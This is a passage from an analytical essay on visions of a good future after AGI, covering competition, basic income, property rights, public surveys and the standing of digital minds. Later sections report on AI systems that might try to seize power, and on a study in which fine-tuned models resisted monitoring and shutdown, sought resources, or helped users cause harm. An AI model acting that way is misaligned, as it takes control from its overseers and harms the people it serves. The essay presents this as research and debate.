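He separates two problems. In an arms race, both sides would rather spend less on weapons, so both gain from an agreement they can keep. He is fairly optimistic about such cases, since AI may make agreements easier to keep. The harder problem involves rivals with nothing to gain from an agreement. He imagines "locusts", agents that want only to grow and to consume resources as fast as possible. They might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent faster, which anyone who wanted to live there, or even to fill it with paperclips, wouldn't do.

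A small difference in speed could matter a great deal. If the locusts travel 1 per cent faster and their rivals leave ten years earlier, the locusts overtake them after about a thousand years and reach every later galaxy on that route first. How bad this is depends on whether a galaxy can be defended with few resources. If it can, slower settlers keep what they already have. Otherwise they have to devote more and more resources to weapons, and an agreement to disarm is impossible because the locusts want to build weapons anyway.

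Locusts are an extreme case, but Carlsmith also lists more ordinary disadvantages for good agents. They may refuse to lie or to make their workers suffer, they may have fragile humans to protect, and they stop to consider whether what they are doing is right, while a rival doesn't. He adds that liberal democracies have done well for about a hundred years, which is a small sample for concluding that they always will.

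The usual remedy is to prevent dangerous competitors from appearing or growing, which might mean limiting reproduction, military power and settlement in space. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would require much of this, and finds it frightening, because a body strong enough to enforce such limits could become a tyranny or stop all change. Nozick's framework has the same problem, because it needs someone strong enough to protect the right to leave.

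He also considers whether a world of locusts would be as empty as it sounds. Locusts would have to be superintelligent to build spaceships and beat their rivals, and any mind that models itself might be conscious. Some might also cooperate, but this doesn't reassure him, because people who cooperate with equals are often cruel to the weak. He thinks unlimited competition could plausibly be terrible.

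### Two states or many

Another pair of talks at the July workshop dealt with competition between governments. Morgan MacInnes, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, presented work with Allan Dafoe on how new technology can make governments treat their citizens worse. Schaeffer (2025) summarises the argument in *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*. A society's institutions affect both how well its people live and how well it competes, so over time competition selects some institutions and eliminates others. If a new technology gives an advantage to institutions that are bad for people, those institutions will spread, even if the technology looks harmless. Schaeffer couldn't decide whether the talk was "full of platitudes" or "clearly wrong".

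The logic is sound, but it doesn't establish how often competition is that severe. Governments differ enormously in how they treat people, and most survive. In a discussion of *The Intelligence Curse*, a contributor to the series replies that the pressure may be barely noticeable for decades and then appear suddenly in a crisis. The world wars, for instance, forced many states to reorganise within a few years. If the arrival of AGI brings several crises at once, a government might have to choose quickly between its citizens' welfare and its own survival.

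Liam Patell, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, answered MacInnes. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, Patell used evolutionary game theory to argue that states can settle into a pattern that preserves welfare under certain conditions, such as when only two compete.

A textbook game, simpler than an evolutionary model, shows one way this could happen. Each year, two governments decide whether to keep spending on their citizens or to cut that spending and build up their power. In each cell, the first number is how much government A values the result, and the second is how much government B values it.

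| | B keeps welfare | B cuts welfare |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps welfare** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A cuts welfare** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the two governments play once, each does better by cutting welfare, whatever the other does, so both end up with 1 point. If they play every year, each can promise to keep welfare until the other cuts it, and then to cut its own for good. A government that breaks this arrangement gains 2 points this year (5 instead of 3) but loses 2 in every later year (1 instead of 3). A government therefore does better by keeping welfare if it values next year's points at least half as much as this year's.

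Two states can hold to such an arrangement more easily than many can, because each knows whom to watch and whom to blame. If each government has a 90 per cent chance of restraining itself, the chance that all of them do so is 81 per cent with two governments and 35 per cent with ten. There is also some historical support for the idea that pressure falls when there are fewer rivals. *Technological change and the international system* finds that over the past two hundred years countries adopted new technology more slowly when a few states held most of the power, but it does not examine how governments treated their people.

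AGI could break the arrangement in two ways. First, a year's lead might let one country dominate the other permanently, leaving no later years in which the other could punish it. Second, the 3 in the table is right only if each government values its citizens' welfare. If a government doesn't, the game gives it no reason to be kind, even if kindness would be safe. Two governments that coordinate perfectly might also agree to rule everybody else together.

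### Care between unequals

In a July 2025 talk, Richard Ngo argued that future beings will differ enormously in power and intelligence, so people should aim for healthy relationships between unequals, like the one between a parent and a child. A small child has no bargaining power but usually does well because its parents want it to.

The example shows that the strong can care reliably for the weak. But evolution made parents love their children over millions of years, and neighbours and courts step in when parents fail. Someone in the audience therefore asked how to start love and care between people and far more capable beings. According to Schaeffer's notes, Ngo answered that an earlier version of his idea had been an aristocracy in which only the wishes of the more capable counted, and that combining it with modern ideas of equality was new. Children also grow up and stop needing this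 care. If people stayed dependent forever, the relationship Ngo describes might be closer to the one between adults and their frail parents, who depend on affection, memory and the law.

Retired people are the best everyday evidence that a good arrangement could last once human labour is not needed. They do little paid work, yet rich democracies spend more public money on pensions than on schools, so people can keep political power without being economically useful. But pensioners vote in large numbers, many have working children, and most taxpayers expect to be old one day, whereas the owners of AI companies would not expect to need a basic income.

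### What a world basic income would cost

At the second workshop, in December 2025, Anna Yelizarova of the Windfall Trust pointed out that a proper global basic income is enormously expensive. Paying each of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people $10,000 a year would cost about $82 trillion, or 68 per cent of annual world output, which is about $120 trillion. Governments now collect roughly a third of output and already spend it on other things.

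Growth changes the picture quickly if the payment and the population stay the same.

| Doublings of world output | World output a year | Share needed to pay everyone $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $120 trillion | 68% |
| 1 | $240 trillion | 34% |
| 2 | $480 trillion | 17% |
| 3 | $960 trillion | 9% |
| 6 | $7,680 trillion | 1% |

Optimists can point to the last row, where a tax of about 1 per cent would support everyone on Earth. Even three doublings would take 70 years at 3 per cent annual growth, but eight years at 30 per cent. The difficult period comes first, when many people have lost their wages but the world isn't yet rich enough to replace that income easily.

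At the same workshop, Anton Korinek urged people to talk about relative prices instead of lower costs. Suppose a woman lives on $10,000 a year, spending $3,000 on the land under her home and $7,000 on everything else. Output then grows eightfold, and AI cuts the price of everything except land by 90%, so her other goods now cost $700. But nobody can make more land in her city. If landowners keep receiving the same share of all spending, her rent for the land rises eightfold with output, to $24,000. She now needs $24,700 a year to live as she did before.

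If everyone's costs changed like hers, the payment would have to rise to $24,700, which would take 21 per cent of output after three doublings instead of 9 per cent. Further growth would hardly reduce that share, because rents would keep rising with output. A fixed payment can therefore become cheap for governments because it no longer covers people's housing. Rents might rise less than this, since robots could build taller buildings or new cities, but the same problem could affect energy or anything else that data centres also need. Governments could avoid much of the problem by guaranteeing homes directly, or by taxing land, as Altman proposed in 2021, since the tax would bring in more as rents rose.

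A world income also needs someone to pay people in other countries. Rich donor governments gave about a third of 1 per cent of national income in foreign aid in 2024. If the whole world gave at that rate, it would raise about $48 a person each year, and output would have to double nearly eight times before this reached $10,000. So even ungenerous countries could one day end poverty at little cost to themselves. But in the meantime, a country with no AI industry would have little to offer in exchange, and no way to threaten the donors if the payments stopped. People who want a lasting claim to this income probably have to secure it while others still need their work.

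### Whether property rights would hold

The obvious alternative to depending on a government's goodwill is for ordinary people to own shares in AI companies, so that they receive part of the profits whether or not anyone needs their labour. The *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* describes the best existing plan as basically "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold".

Owners who were no longer useful have sometimes kept their property for centuries. The Grosvenor family acquired through a marriage in 1677 the fields that became Mayfair and Belgravia, two of London's most expensive districts. The family still owns much of that land, although Britain stopped depending on its aristocracy long ago. One reason is that other owners also benefit from secure property, so an attack on one owner's property alarms the rest. Powerful people in an AI economy would also have property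 to protect, and AI systems that made contracts with one another might benefit from reliable courts.

Russian landowners had titles just as old, and lost everything within months of the revolution in 1917. Owners can also lose nearly everything without any change in who owns what. Germans who held government bonds in 1923 still had them at the end of the year, but inflation had made them worthless. A company could issue new shares until the old ones were a tiny fraction of the total. If AI systems write and interpret the law, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, small shareholders might not understand what had happened until it was over.

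The disagreement is partly about who might take people's property. If people still run the economy, the Grosvenors are a fair precedent for keeping it, since rich people have good reasons to respect one another's property rights. But if AI systems with their own goals hold the real power, people would keep their property only as long as that suited the AI systems.

Even secure property rights would not be enough, because the poorest half of the world's adults own only about 2 per cent of its wealth. Most of them would own almost nothing when wages disappeared, and the same rights would protect the people who owned everything else from having to share it. Somebody would need to spread ownership more widely before making it secure.

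### Aligned AI as guarantor

Some optimists think these concerns underestimate superintelligence. They argue that an aligned superintelligence can protect people's incomes and votes better than any strike or constitution could, and that our other worries are mostly a failure of imagination. Plan A takes a version of this view when it entrusts the final safeguards of government to AI systems. A few people who followed the December workshop would even move from AGI to superintelligence as fast as possible to shorten the unstable period between them, though this would also leave less time to find out whether the superintelligence was aligned.

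Kulveit and colleagues reply that aligning each AI system with its user doesn't align society. Suppose a company's AI is told to cut costs and replaces the last human department, a lobbyist's AI persuades parliament to relax a rule, and a government's AI recommends the cheaper of two pension schemes. All three have done what their users asked, but together they have left people with less influence, which no one chose.

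This argument is persuasive for AI that merely obeys, but weaker for AI advisers that understand their users' interests and can negotiate with one another. If a thousand employers would all prefer a society that kept its workers' influence, their advisers might notice this and arrange an agreement. They couldn't do so if some employers preferred that workers lose their influence, or if a foreign rival refused to join. A single AI that looked after humanity as a whole would solve that problem, but it would need to be stronger than every government and company. Everything would then depend on its being aligned, and people would have the benevolent ruler that Aguirre and Buterin want to avoid.

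The *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, the third in the series, asked in 2026 whether any stable arrangement preserves "non-competitive human values". The announced talks included one by Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, on "a typical, reasonably-good future", and one by Anton Leicht on "the permanent periphery". Both titles suggest that by then the discussion had moved from whether people could lose influence to what would follow if they kept some.

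### Evidence that would separate the sides

Pessimists such as Drago and Laine expect that as wages fall as a share of output, governments will gradually spend less on schools and health, or attach conditions to the money, starting with the governments that rely most on taxes from AI companies. Optimists expect democracies to behave like Norway and increase payments at least as fast as wages disappear. Researchers could test these predictions by comparing countries within a few years of large job losses.

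Good results in those years would be weaker evidence than bad ones, because people will still have some power to strike and protest. Autocracies that replace police officers and soldiers with AI may provide earlier evidence. Eibl and Hertog's account implies that welfare spending in these autocracies should fall once the rulers no longer fear revolt. If spending didn't fall, habit, pride or concern for the public would matter more than the pessimists think.

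Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of output, how many major corporate decisions are made mostly by AI systems, and how much those systems spend without supervision. These figures would measure how much people had delegated, but people can delegate a great deal and still be well served, as clients of a good lawyer are. It would be more informative to follow cases in which the public wants something different from what the AI-run economy would otherwise produce. If voters decide to keep human judges, or to stop a data centre from taking a town's farmland, researchers can record whether the voters get their way and what they give up for it.

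Nobody can test the locusts this way, but physicists and military analysts could work out how hard it is to defend a star system. Their answer would affect how much central control a good future needs. Societies could tolerate a few ruthless neighbours if defence turns out to be easy. If attack is much easier than defence, they would have to stop such neighbours from arising at all, and they would need to decide before the first ships leave who is allowed to do that.

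## Who gets to describe the good future, and who it is for

Company heads, philosophers and forecasters, most of them in a few rich countries, wrote nearly all the visions discussed so far. The rules they propose, including those on who may settle the stars, would apply to billions of people who had no part in writing them, and perhaps to animals and digital minds.

### Three manifestos

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compared the futures that three rival groups imagine, using one text from each. *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), represents people who fear extinction. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023) represents accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible. The research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) represents critics of the harm AI already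 does, such as surveillance and racial bias. Oldenburg and Papyshev asked what society each text hopes for, who wins and loses in it, what part science plays, and how much people can still change.

| Text | What makes a future better | Who should bring it about | What to do about AI now |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | People survive, since every other good depends on it | Governments acting together | Build a worldwide "off switch" and halt or strictly limit development |
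| Andreessen | Intelligence and energy grow until nothing is scarce | Entrepreneurs in free markets | Build faster, with little regulation |
| DAIR | Technology serves marginalised communities, and power is spread more evenly | The communities themselves, as paid partners in research | Build what communities need and refuse harmful systems |

DAIR's text is the only one of the three that treats refusing a technology as an achievement.

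Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three groups treat the future as fixed unless people follow their advice, and recommend judging policies by observable results instead. The charge of determinism seems unfair. A doctor who says a patient will die without surgery isn't a fatalist, and all three texts likewise urge people to act.

Three documents also can't represent three movements, and Oldenburg and Papyshev call their study a snapshot. MIRI's text sets out a problem, so it was unlikely to describe everyday life in a good future, and DAIR's explains how an institute does research. If the study could have included "AI 2040: Plan A", which appeared a year later, the people who fear extinction would have seemed to have much to say about incomes, elections and galaxies.

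### The complaint about a narrow circle

The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that consults the public about AI, complains that a small number of people make decisions about AI that will affect everyone. MacAskill partly agrees. In his interview with Wiblin, he says that a few people inside the AI companies are choosing the character of systems that may one day do most of the world's work and will advise heads of state and ordinary voters.

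A good idea can come from anyone, but it still matters who describes the good future, because there is no way to test a vision of the good life independently of people's values. Researchers can test a vaccine without sharing its inventors' values, so people can accept it even though only a few people invented it. If the author of a vision never thought about caring for elderly parents, for example, only people who do are likely to notice the omission.

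The companies' reply is to survey the public. Anthropic (2026) says that companies shouldn't set AI's direction alone, and that they can better meet the public's hopes if they measure them. This is sensible, but the company still writes the questions and decides what to do about the answers. In its survey of Americans, only 15 per cent trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution on the list, compared with 43 per cent for independent experts.

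### What contest entrants imagined

In 2022 the Future of Life Institute tried to involve more people in describing a good future by holding a contest. It offered up to $100,000 in total for hopeful and plausible accounts of the year 2045, and 144 teams from 44 countries entered. Under the rules on the institute's *Worldbuilding competition* page, AGI had to have existed for at least five years by 2045, with the United States, the European Union and China in an uneasy balance and no major war or other global catastrophe before then. Each team wrote a timeline with events and a statistic for every year from 2022, two stories about a day in somebody's life, and short answers to set questions.

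These rules made entrants describe ordinary life and the path to that future, which many professional visions skip. They also let entrants assume a stable balance of power, which is most of what Plan A has to argue for.

Mako Yass, a programmer and self-described "stray philosopher-designer" from Auckland, won first prize with a world called "To Light". As Yass explains in an episode of the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine* podcast series, dove-shaped drones hand out a free drug that cures most diseases and greatly extends life. People can also move their minds into a form stronger than the brain. Everyone receives an equal share of all the resources humanity will ever reach, much like the tickets in Plan A, along with excellent financial advice to help them keep it. Yass thinks the advice might be enough to keep the world fairly equal, but isn't sure.

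In Yass's world, people keep AI safe by testing what each system intends and expects before releasing it. When tests show that a new system expects human extinction within 50 years of its release, the shock leads countries to build a safe one together.

Some people in "To Light" refuse the drug and live in simpler communities closer to nature. Nobody forces them to take it, and they can change their minds later. Yass says a positive future must accommodate them, but also regards each of their deaths as a tragedy and wants the people who take the drug to keep trying to persuade them. Someone who refused for religious reasons might find it distressing to be pressed to reconsider for two centuries, even by friendly people.

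In "Core Central", which shared second prize, a single AGI governs the whole world and nation states eventually lose their importance. That is close to what Nozick and MacAskill most want to avoid. According to *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022), by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), the entry was by a joint team from CSER and Stephen Cave's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Anyone could enter, but one of the top prizes went to people who already studied the subject professionally.

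### What people say they want

When asked directly, members of the public describe more modest hopes. In December 2025, Anthropic had a version of its AI model Claude interview 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries. The main question, according to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, was "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?" Claude then sorted each person's answer into one category.

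| Main hope | Share of users |
|---|---|
| Doing better work | 18.8% |
| Personal growth and well-being | 13.7% |
| Help with managing daily life | 13.5% |
| More free time | 11.1% |
| Financial independence | 9.7% |
| Solving society's problems | 9.4% |
| Starting or growing a business | 8.7% |
| Learning | 8.4% |
| Creative work | 5.6% |

Many users began by talking about productivity, but when the interviewer asked why they wanted it, they talked about their families. A worker in Colombia was glad that AI had freed up time to cook with their mother on a Tuesday. People in Africa more often wanted help starting a business, while those in North America more often wanted help managing daily life.

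The low figure for solving society's problems is probably due largely to the question, which asked what AI would do "for you". When Anthropic gave Americans a list of 17 hopes and asked for their top three, 48 per cent chose curing diseases such as cancer, the most popular answer. The polling company YouGov recruited the 51,993 respondents to that survey, all aged 16 and over, and weighted the sample to match the population. The interviews included only people who already used Claude and asked about hopes before fears, so the answers are likely to be more optimistic than the general public's would be.

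Unlike those two studies, a survey by the Collective Intelligence Project and the Windfall Trust asked people to choose between societies. The 1,041 participants, in 64 countries, compared a "Guaranteed Jobs Society" with shorter hours and better conditions to a "Guaranteed Income Society" in which work is no longer central. AI handles most tasks in both. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* reports that 52 per cent chose jobs and 39 per cent chose income. Those who preferred jobs mostly talked about purpose, identity and the company of other people, though only about 27 per cent of participants said their present job was good by their own standards.

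This is awkward for Musk and others who promise that work will become optional. It is also awkward for the people who chose jobs, because if AI handles most tasks, many of the guaranteed jobs might exist only to keep people busy. Bostrom would call that artificial purpose, and might say it is fine as long as people don't mind. More of them would probably be satisfied with a guaranteed job visiting hospital patients than with one checking forms an AI has already checked.

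The participants' most popular reason for sharing AI's wealth, chosen by 46 per cent, was that AI is built on shared human knowledge, while 32 per cent saw sharing as compensation for lost jobs. The reason could affect how long people receive a share, because compensation can stop when someone finds work, but a claim based on shared knowledge has no obvious end date.

Asked what they would want for their community if AI automated many jobs, 57 per cent of survey respondents chose free public services and 10 per cent chose cash. Yet 67 per cent wanted a global AI fund to send cash straight to individuals. The Collective Intelligence Project suspects that people want public services but don't trust governments to provide them. That fits another of the survey's findings, that 56 per cent distrusted their government. But the two answers may not conflict, since someone can want a free local hospital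 and still prefer that a distant fund send money instead of trying to run one.

For a fund that had reached global scale, 69 per cent preferred a large representative council to a small team of experts. More of them wanted its members chosen for expertise (48 per cent) than by election (34 per cent). A council chosen for expertise would be hard to remove if it went wrong.

These are among the few public answers to the questions about income and power, but the sample doesn't represent humanity. Participants came from an online recruitment service, and 67 per cent were under 35. The Collective Intelligence Project describes the exercise as a structured dialogue, not a representative poll.

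### Opinions about speed

Most larger polls measure how people feel about AI, not where they would like it to lead. For *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), AP-NORC surveyed 2,140 American adults in September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Sixty-four per cent thought AI was developing too quickly and 8 per cent too slowly. Ortutay and Sanders's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported that about eight in ten respondents said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and a similar share wanted the government to protect workers.

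Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* reports that 63 per cent of Americans said in February that AI was advancing too quickly. Another 16 per cent weren't sure, so the majority doesn't seem to come from pressing undecided people to choose. RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* cites an Ipsos poll in which 63 per cent of American adults agreed that "products and services using artificial intelligence make me nervous". Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, which covers 32 countries, found more excitement in Asia and Latin America and more nervousness in Europe and North America.

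The polls are good evidence that American voters would support a slower pace, but they provide almost no information about what voters would like to do with the extra time. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast could want Aguirre's tools, Plan A's managed slowdown, or a world with no AI at all.

### A vision from the Church

Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), is about protecting the human person in the age of AI. An encyclical is a formal papal letter on the Church's teaching. Because there are about 1.4 billion Catholics, this one may influence more people than everything the AI safety field has written.

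Leo chose his name partly in honour of Leo XIII, whose encyclical *Rerum Novarum* (1891) defended fair wages and workers' associations during an earlier industrial revolution. In this tradition, people have dignity because God made them, whether or not they are useful, so the redundancy that worries Bostrom can't make anyone's life worthless. But the Church also teaches that people develop and serve one another through work, so it would hardly regard a comfortable income as a full replacement for work. The majority who preferred guaranteed jobs might agree, whatever their religion.

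Catholics also disagree with the idea that humanity's final destination is still unknown, because they believe it lies with God and that no technology can supply it. In October 2026 the Pope told AI scientists that many of the ethical principles for AI are already known, and that the world now needs institutions, especially international ones, to put them into practice (*Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*, Catholic World News). If he is right, centuries of reflection would mostly delay what people already ought to do.

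But the Church's own history is a reason to keep reflecting. In 1864 Pius IX condemned the view that everyone is free to choose the religion they think true, but in 1965 the Second Vatican Council declared that people have a right to religious freedom. If the world had locked in the best Catholic principles of 1864, it would have locked in that condemnation too.

### If digital minds count

In Marta's solved world, an AI designed the boat race she enjoyed. Nobody needs to thank the AI if it is a tool. But if it is a mind that can suffer or be bored, somebody should have asked whether it wanted to design the race, and the description of this good society has left out one of its members.

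Nobody knows whether any AI system has experiences. In 2025, the Collective Intelligence Project held seven rounds of discussion with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. Its report *How the World Lives with AI* found that 36.3 per cent had felt that an AI truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious. Such feelings are weak evidence that an AI has experiences, because companies can train a system to seem conscious, which helps to sell companionship, or to deny being conscious, which avoids awkward questions about whether it should be paid.

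Voting would be the first thing to fail. Suppose a town has 10,000 human voters and gives the vote to one digital mind. If the mind makes 10,000 copies of itself before the election, digital minds outnumber people by one. The town could allow one vote for each family of copies, but after ten years one copy might run a hospital and another a farm, and their views might differ as much as those of two sisters, so a shared vote might not represent them both. A company could also get around the rule by building 10,000 slightly different minds.

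Another solution is to require separate majorities among humans and digital minds. Belgium similarly requires majorities of both its Dutch-speaking and French-speaking members of parliament for its most important laws. Neither group can then outvote the other, but each can block the other, and in 2010 and 2011 Belgium took 541 days to form a government. A society could instead protect digital minds without letting them vote, as countries do with children, although children eventually gain the vote and digital minds never would.

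Ownership is just as difficult. Many plans for supporting people after their jobs disappear, including citizens' shares in AI companies, give them part of what AI produces. These plans assume that AI systems don't own their earnings. If digital minds did all the work and kept half of the income, people would have half as much to live on. The loss would matter less in an economy that doubles every year, as in Plan A, because people would recover it in a year. In an economy growing at 3 per cent, that would take more than 23 years.

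A right to wages might not help the digital minds much either. Suppose an AI accountant earns $10 an hour and costs $1 an hour to run. Anyone allowed to copy it can profit by running more copies, and competition between the copies will push the wage towards $1. To earn more than their running costs, digital minds would need a limit on copying, a minimum wage or property of their own.

### Paying AI systems, or making them want to serve

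MacAskill wants to start paying AI systems soon, mostly to keep humans safe. A system that might succeed in seizing power has less reason to try if it already has something to lose. He thinks rebellions are rare in rich democracies for the same reason. He suggests giving AI systems an income and welfare standards. Companies could also offer, say, $1 million to any system that can show it is misaligned.

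The payment needed to keep an AI from trying to seize the world economy depends on its attitude to risk. In the interview, MacAskill values that economy at roughly $1,000 trillion. If an AI has an even chance of taking it all and values every dollar equally, it would accept only an offer of more than $500 trillion. If each tenfold increase in wealth is instead worth the same to the AI, and a failed attempt would leave it with $1,000, it would accept anything over $1 billion, which is halfway between the two outcomes when counted in tenfold steps. MacAskill therefore wants developers to train AI systems to prefer a modest guaranteed gain to a gamble on a much larger one.

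The AI would also have to believe the offer. It can't sue a company that breaks its promise, and the offer might be one of 10,000 tests of its loyalty. MacAskill suggests that independent non-profits could hold the money, as they do for people who have paid to be frozen after death. Developers could also agree on "honesty strings", phrases they promise never to use when deceiving an AI, though one company that broke this promise could make the phrases worthless for everyone.

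Developers could avoid bargaining by building AI systems that love to serve, and it is hard to name anything such a system loses if it gets what it wants. But most people would be appalled by a scientist who bred humans to enjoy servitude, even if the humans were grateful. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argue that an AI with the moral standing of a person should have self-respect and the freedom to explore other values, for much the same reason that a designed mind should be able to leave the society that made it.

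Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026), in *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, tested what happens when developers choose one character or the other. They fine-tuned several language models on three sets of principles. The "virtuous" principles, drawn from Aristotle's ethics, encourage excellence, honesty, justice, autonomy and a sense of self-worth. The "subordinate" principles adapt Aristotle's notorious account of the natural slave, who accepts the goals that a master sets. The "generic" principles are to be helpful and harmless.

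As the models became more virtuous, they more often showed traits that would be dangerous in a far more powerful system, such as resisting constant monitoring or seeking more resources. The subordinate models showed the fewest of these traits but were the most willing to help users with weapons, misinformation and other harm, because they also obeyed users with bad intentions.

The first result is partly built into the design, because models that learn to value autonomy will object more to unexplained requests to shut them down. Whether this would be dangerous depends on what else they value. The result about misuse is more informative, because the subordinate principles contained no instruction to help criminals. Del Pinal and colleagues also assume that a mind flourishes through freedom and self-directed projects. If well-being is just pleasure or getting what one wants, a happy servant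 has a high level of well-being, and much of the conflict between safety and AI welfare disappears.

### The Pope's warning about personhood

In the same October speech, Leo XIV warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility. This is a real danger, because if an AI doctor were a legal person and killed a patient, its maker could tell the family to sue the AI, which might own nothing. When the European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most advanced robots might become "electronic persons", more than 150 experts signed an open letter against it, partly for this reason.

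But paying an AI wouldn't have to free its developer from liability. Employers pay their staff and are still liable for most of the harm those staff do at work. The law also protects dogs from cruelty without treating them as persons, and makes the owner pay when one bites. Legislators could likewise forbid the mistreatment of AI systems and keep developers liable for whatever the systems do.

MacAskill's contracts require more than that, because somebody has to be able to enforce them. If a human trustee held the money and could sue on the AI's behalf, the AI might not need to be a legal person. The Pope and MacAskill could both accept this while AI systems remain under human direction. They would probably disagree about a digital mind that clearly suffered and asked to speak for itself, because worries about human responsibility call for care in how the law recognises such a mind but don't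 justify ignoring it.

### Animals

Animals can't enter contests or answer surveys, and most visions mention them briefly, if at all. In Forethought's "common-sense utopia", animals suffer very little and Earth is an unspoilt natural paradise. These two promises conflict. A cod can lay millions of eggs, and nearly all the young that hatch starve or are eaten within weeks, so if fish larvae can suffer, an unspoilt ocean contains an enormous amount of suffering. Preventing it would mean managing nature so closely that it was no longer wild. Farm animals are an easier case, because cheap meat grown from cells could replace most animal farms without anybody having to change their diet. So far, though, people have let farm animals suffer for the sake of cheaper food. That is the most relevant evidence we have about how people would treat digital minds, which would also be useful and, at first,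 just as unable to object.

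## Whether the AI safety field has neglected the question

Most visions of a good future include little about animals or digital minds. Some people close to AI safety complain more broadly that hardly anyone has described a good future at all. They don't all mean the same thing by a vision, though, so a piece of writing that satisfies one of them might not satisfy another.

### What the critics say is missing

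In January 2026 MacAskill wrote for Forethought that "almost no one has articulated a positive vision for what comes after superintelligence". He qualifies this in footnotes, where he credits Bostrom and Drexler with tackling parts of the problem and lists the benefits that Amodei, Altman and others have described, though he calls these "a far cry from a complete positive vision". He wants a vision that deals with all the large changes AGI would bring and helps people decide what to do first, without being a blueprint.

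David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, helped organise the July 2025 workshop on life after AGI. In the *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, he wrote that he hoped it would make more people realise that "there is still basically no plan or positive vision out there". Duvenaud is asking for a believable course of events in which human interests still count after AGI. A dull society might meet that request, but a utopia would not if nobody could explain how it would come about. He told the Schwartz Reisman Institute that experts speculate too little about such things, maybe because it looks amateurish.

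Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten in July 2026 that people "can't even visualize what AI going well could look like". He wants a story that Americans could one day tell their children with pride, as they do about D-Day. He mainly criticizes policy debates, in which people propose slightly more or less regulation without saying where either would lead.

All three complained of the gap while introducing work meant to help fill it. MacAskill was starting a series of essays, Duvenaud was announcing another workshop, and Alexander was introducing Plan A. The Future of Life Institute likewise says that positive visions are "in short supply" in *Envisioning Positive Futures with Technology*, a page that encourages people to write more of them. People introducing such work have a reason to make the gap look large, so their complaints should be compared with the record.

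### The record since 2004

- **2004:** Yudkowsky proposes coherent extrapolated volition.
- **2008:** Bostrom publishes "Letter from Utopia".
- **2008–09:** Yudkowsky asks in the Fun Theory essays what would make utopia worth living in.
- **2014:** Alexander imagines an archipelago of small societies that people are free to leave.
- **2018:** Drexler argues that abundance gives rivals a reason to cooperate.
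- **2020:** Ord sets out the long reflection, and Ngo lists ways in which life could get better.
- **2021:** Karnofsky explains why descriptions of utopia put readers off.
- **2022:** The Future of Life Institute holds its worldbuilding contest.
- **2023:** Buterin makes the case for defensive technology.
- **2024:** Bostrom publishes *Deep Utopia*, and Amodei publishes *Machines of Loving Grace*.
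- **2025:** Aguirre argues for AI tools, Foresight Institute publishes two scenarios for 2035, and MacAskill publishes *Better Futures*.
- **2026:** MacAskill proposes viatopia, and the AI Futures Project releases Plan A.

Most of these people also worked on the dangers of AI, so the field did try to imagine a good future. Duvenaud has a stronger complaint, since before 2022 hardly any of these works explained how the world would reach the future they described.

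### Why the visions shrank

Rudolf Laine and Florence Hinder argue in *Positive Visions for AI* (2024) that hopes for AI have shrunk as AI has come closer. They trace the AI safety movement to the SL4 mailing list, where Yudkowsky and others discussed, and hoped to bring about, an intelligence explosion and the settlement of the universe. They give three reasons why people in the movement now talk less about such things.

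The first reason is fear, because people who think extinction is likely and near spend their time trying to prevent it. Yudkowsky is the clearest case. He wrote the Fun Theory essays in his twenties, and in 2025 he published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares. He already thought AI could destroy humanity when he wrote the essays, but he later came to think that this was more likely and that less time remained.

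Laine and Hinder's second reason is that people who work on policy avoid anything that sounds like science fiction. The Plan A team chose to keep galaxies out of its main story, which is direct evidence for this.

The third is that progress in AI gave researchers practical work to do. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an influential paper with Amodei as first author, for example, illustrates its problems with a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase. This was a sensible change, since researchers could run experiments on such problems but not on the settlement of the universe.

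The dates only partly fit this explanation. The list includes few works from between 2009 and 2018, when machine learning was taking over the field, though a different selection might fill some of the gap. Works have appeared more often since 2022, with at least five published after Laine and Hinder's essay. If visions shrank as AI approached, their scope shrank more than their number. Yudkowsky's early essays are about what minds could enjoy over millions of years, while Foresight Institute's scenarios stop in 2035 and include container farms.

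Another reason may be that good outcomes are hard to describe concretely. Laine and Hinder's own attempt, *Positive visions for AI*, describes AI assistants that do people's paperwork, tutor them and negotiate for them. It cites the Victorian upper class, the Burning Man festival and rich startup founders in San Francisco as evidence that people could live well without needing to work. But the Victorian upper class depended on servants, and Burning Man lasts only a week, so these examples are weak evidence that a whole society could live this way permanently. When a LessWrong reader complained that the piece still avoided radical futures, Laine and Hinder replied that they had mostly left out concrete outcomes "because it's hard".

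They also worry that writing too much about catastrophe could help cause one. AI systems learn how AI behaves partly from what people write about it, so a model trained on thousands of stories about treacherous machines might imitate them. At Duvenaud's workshop, Jacob Steinhardt, who runs the AI research organisation Transluce, proposed filling the internet with examples of AI acting on good values. That might improve how models behave, but the examples could all show an honest assistant at work without addressing who owns it or who can dismiss its owners.

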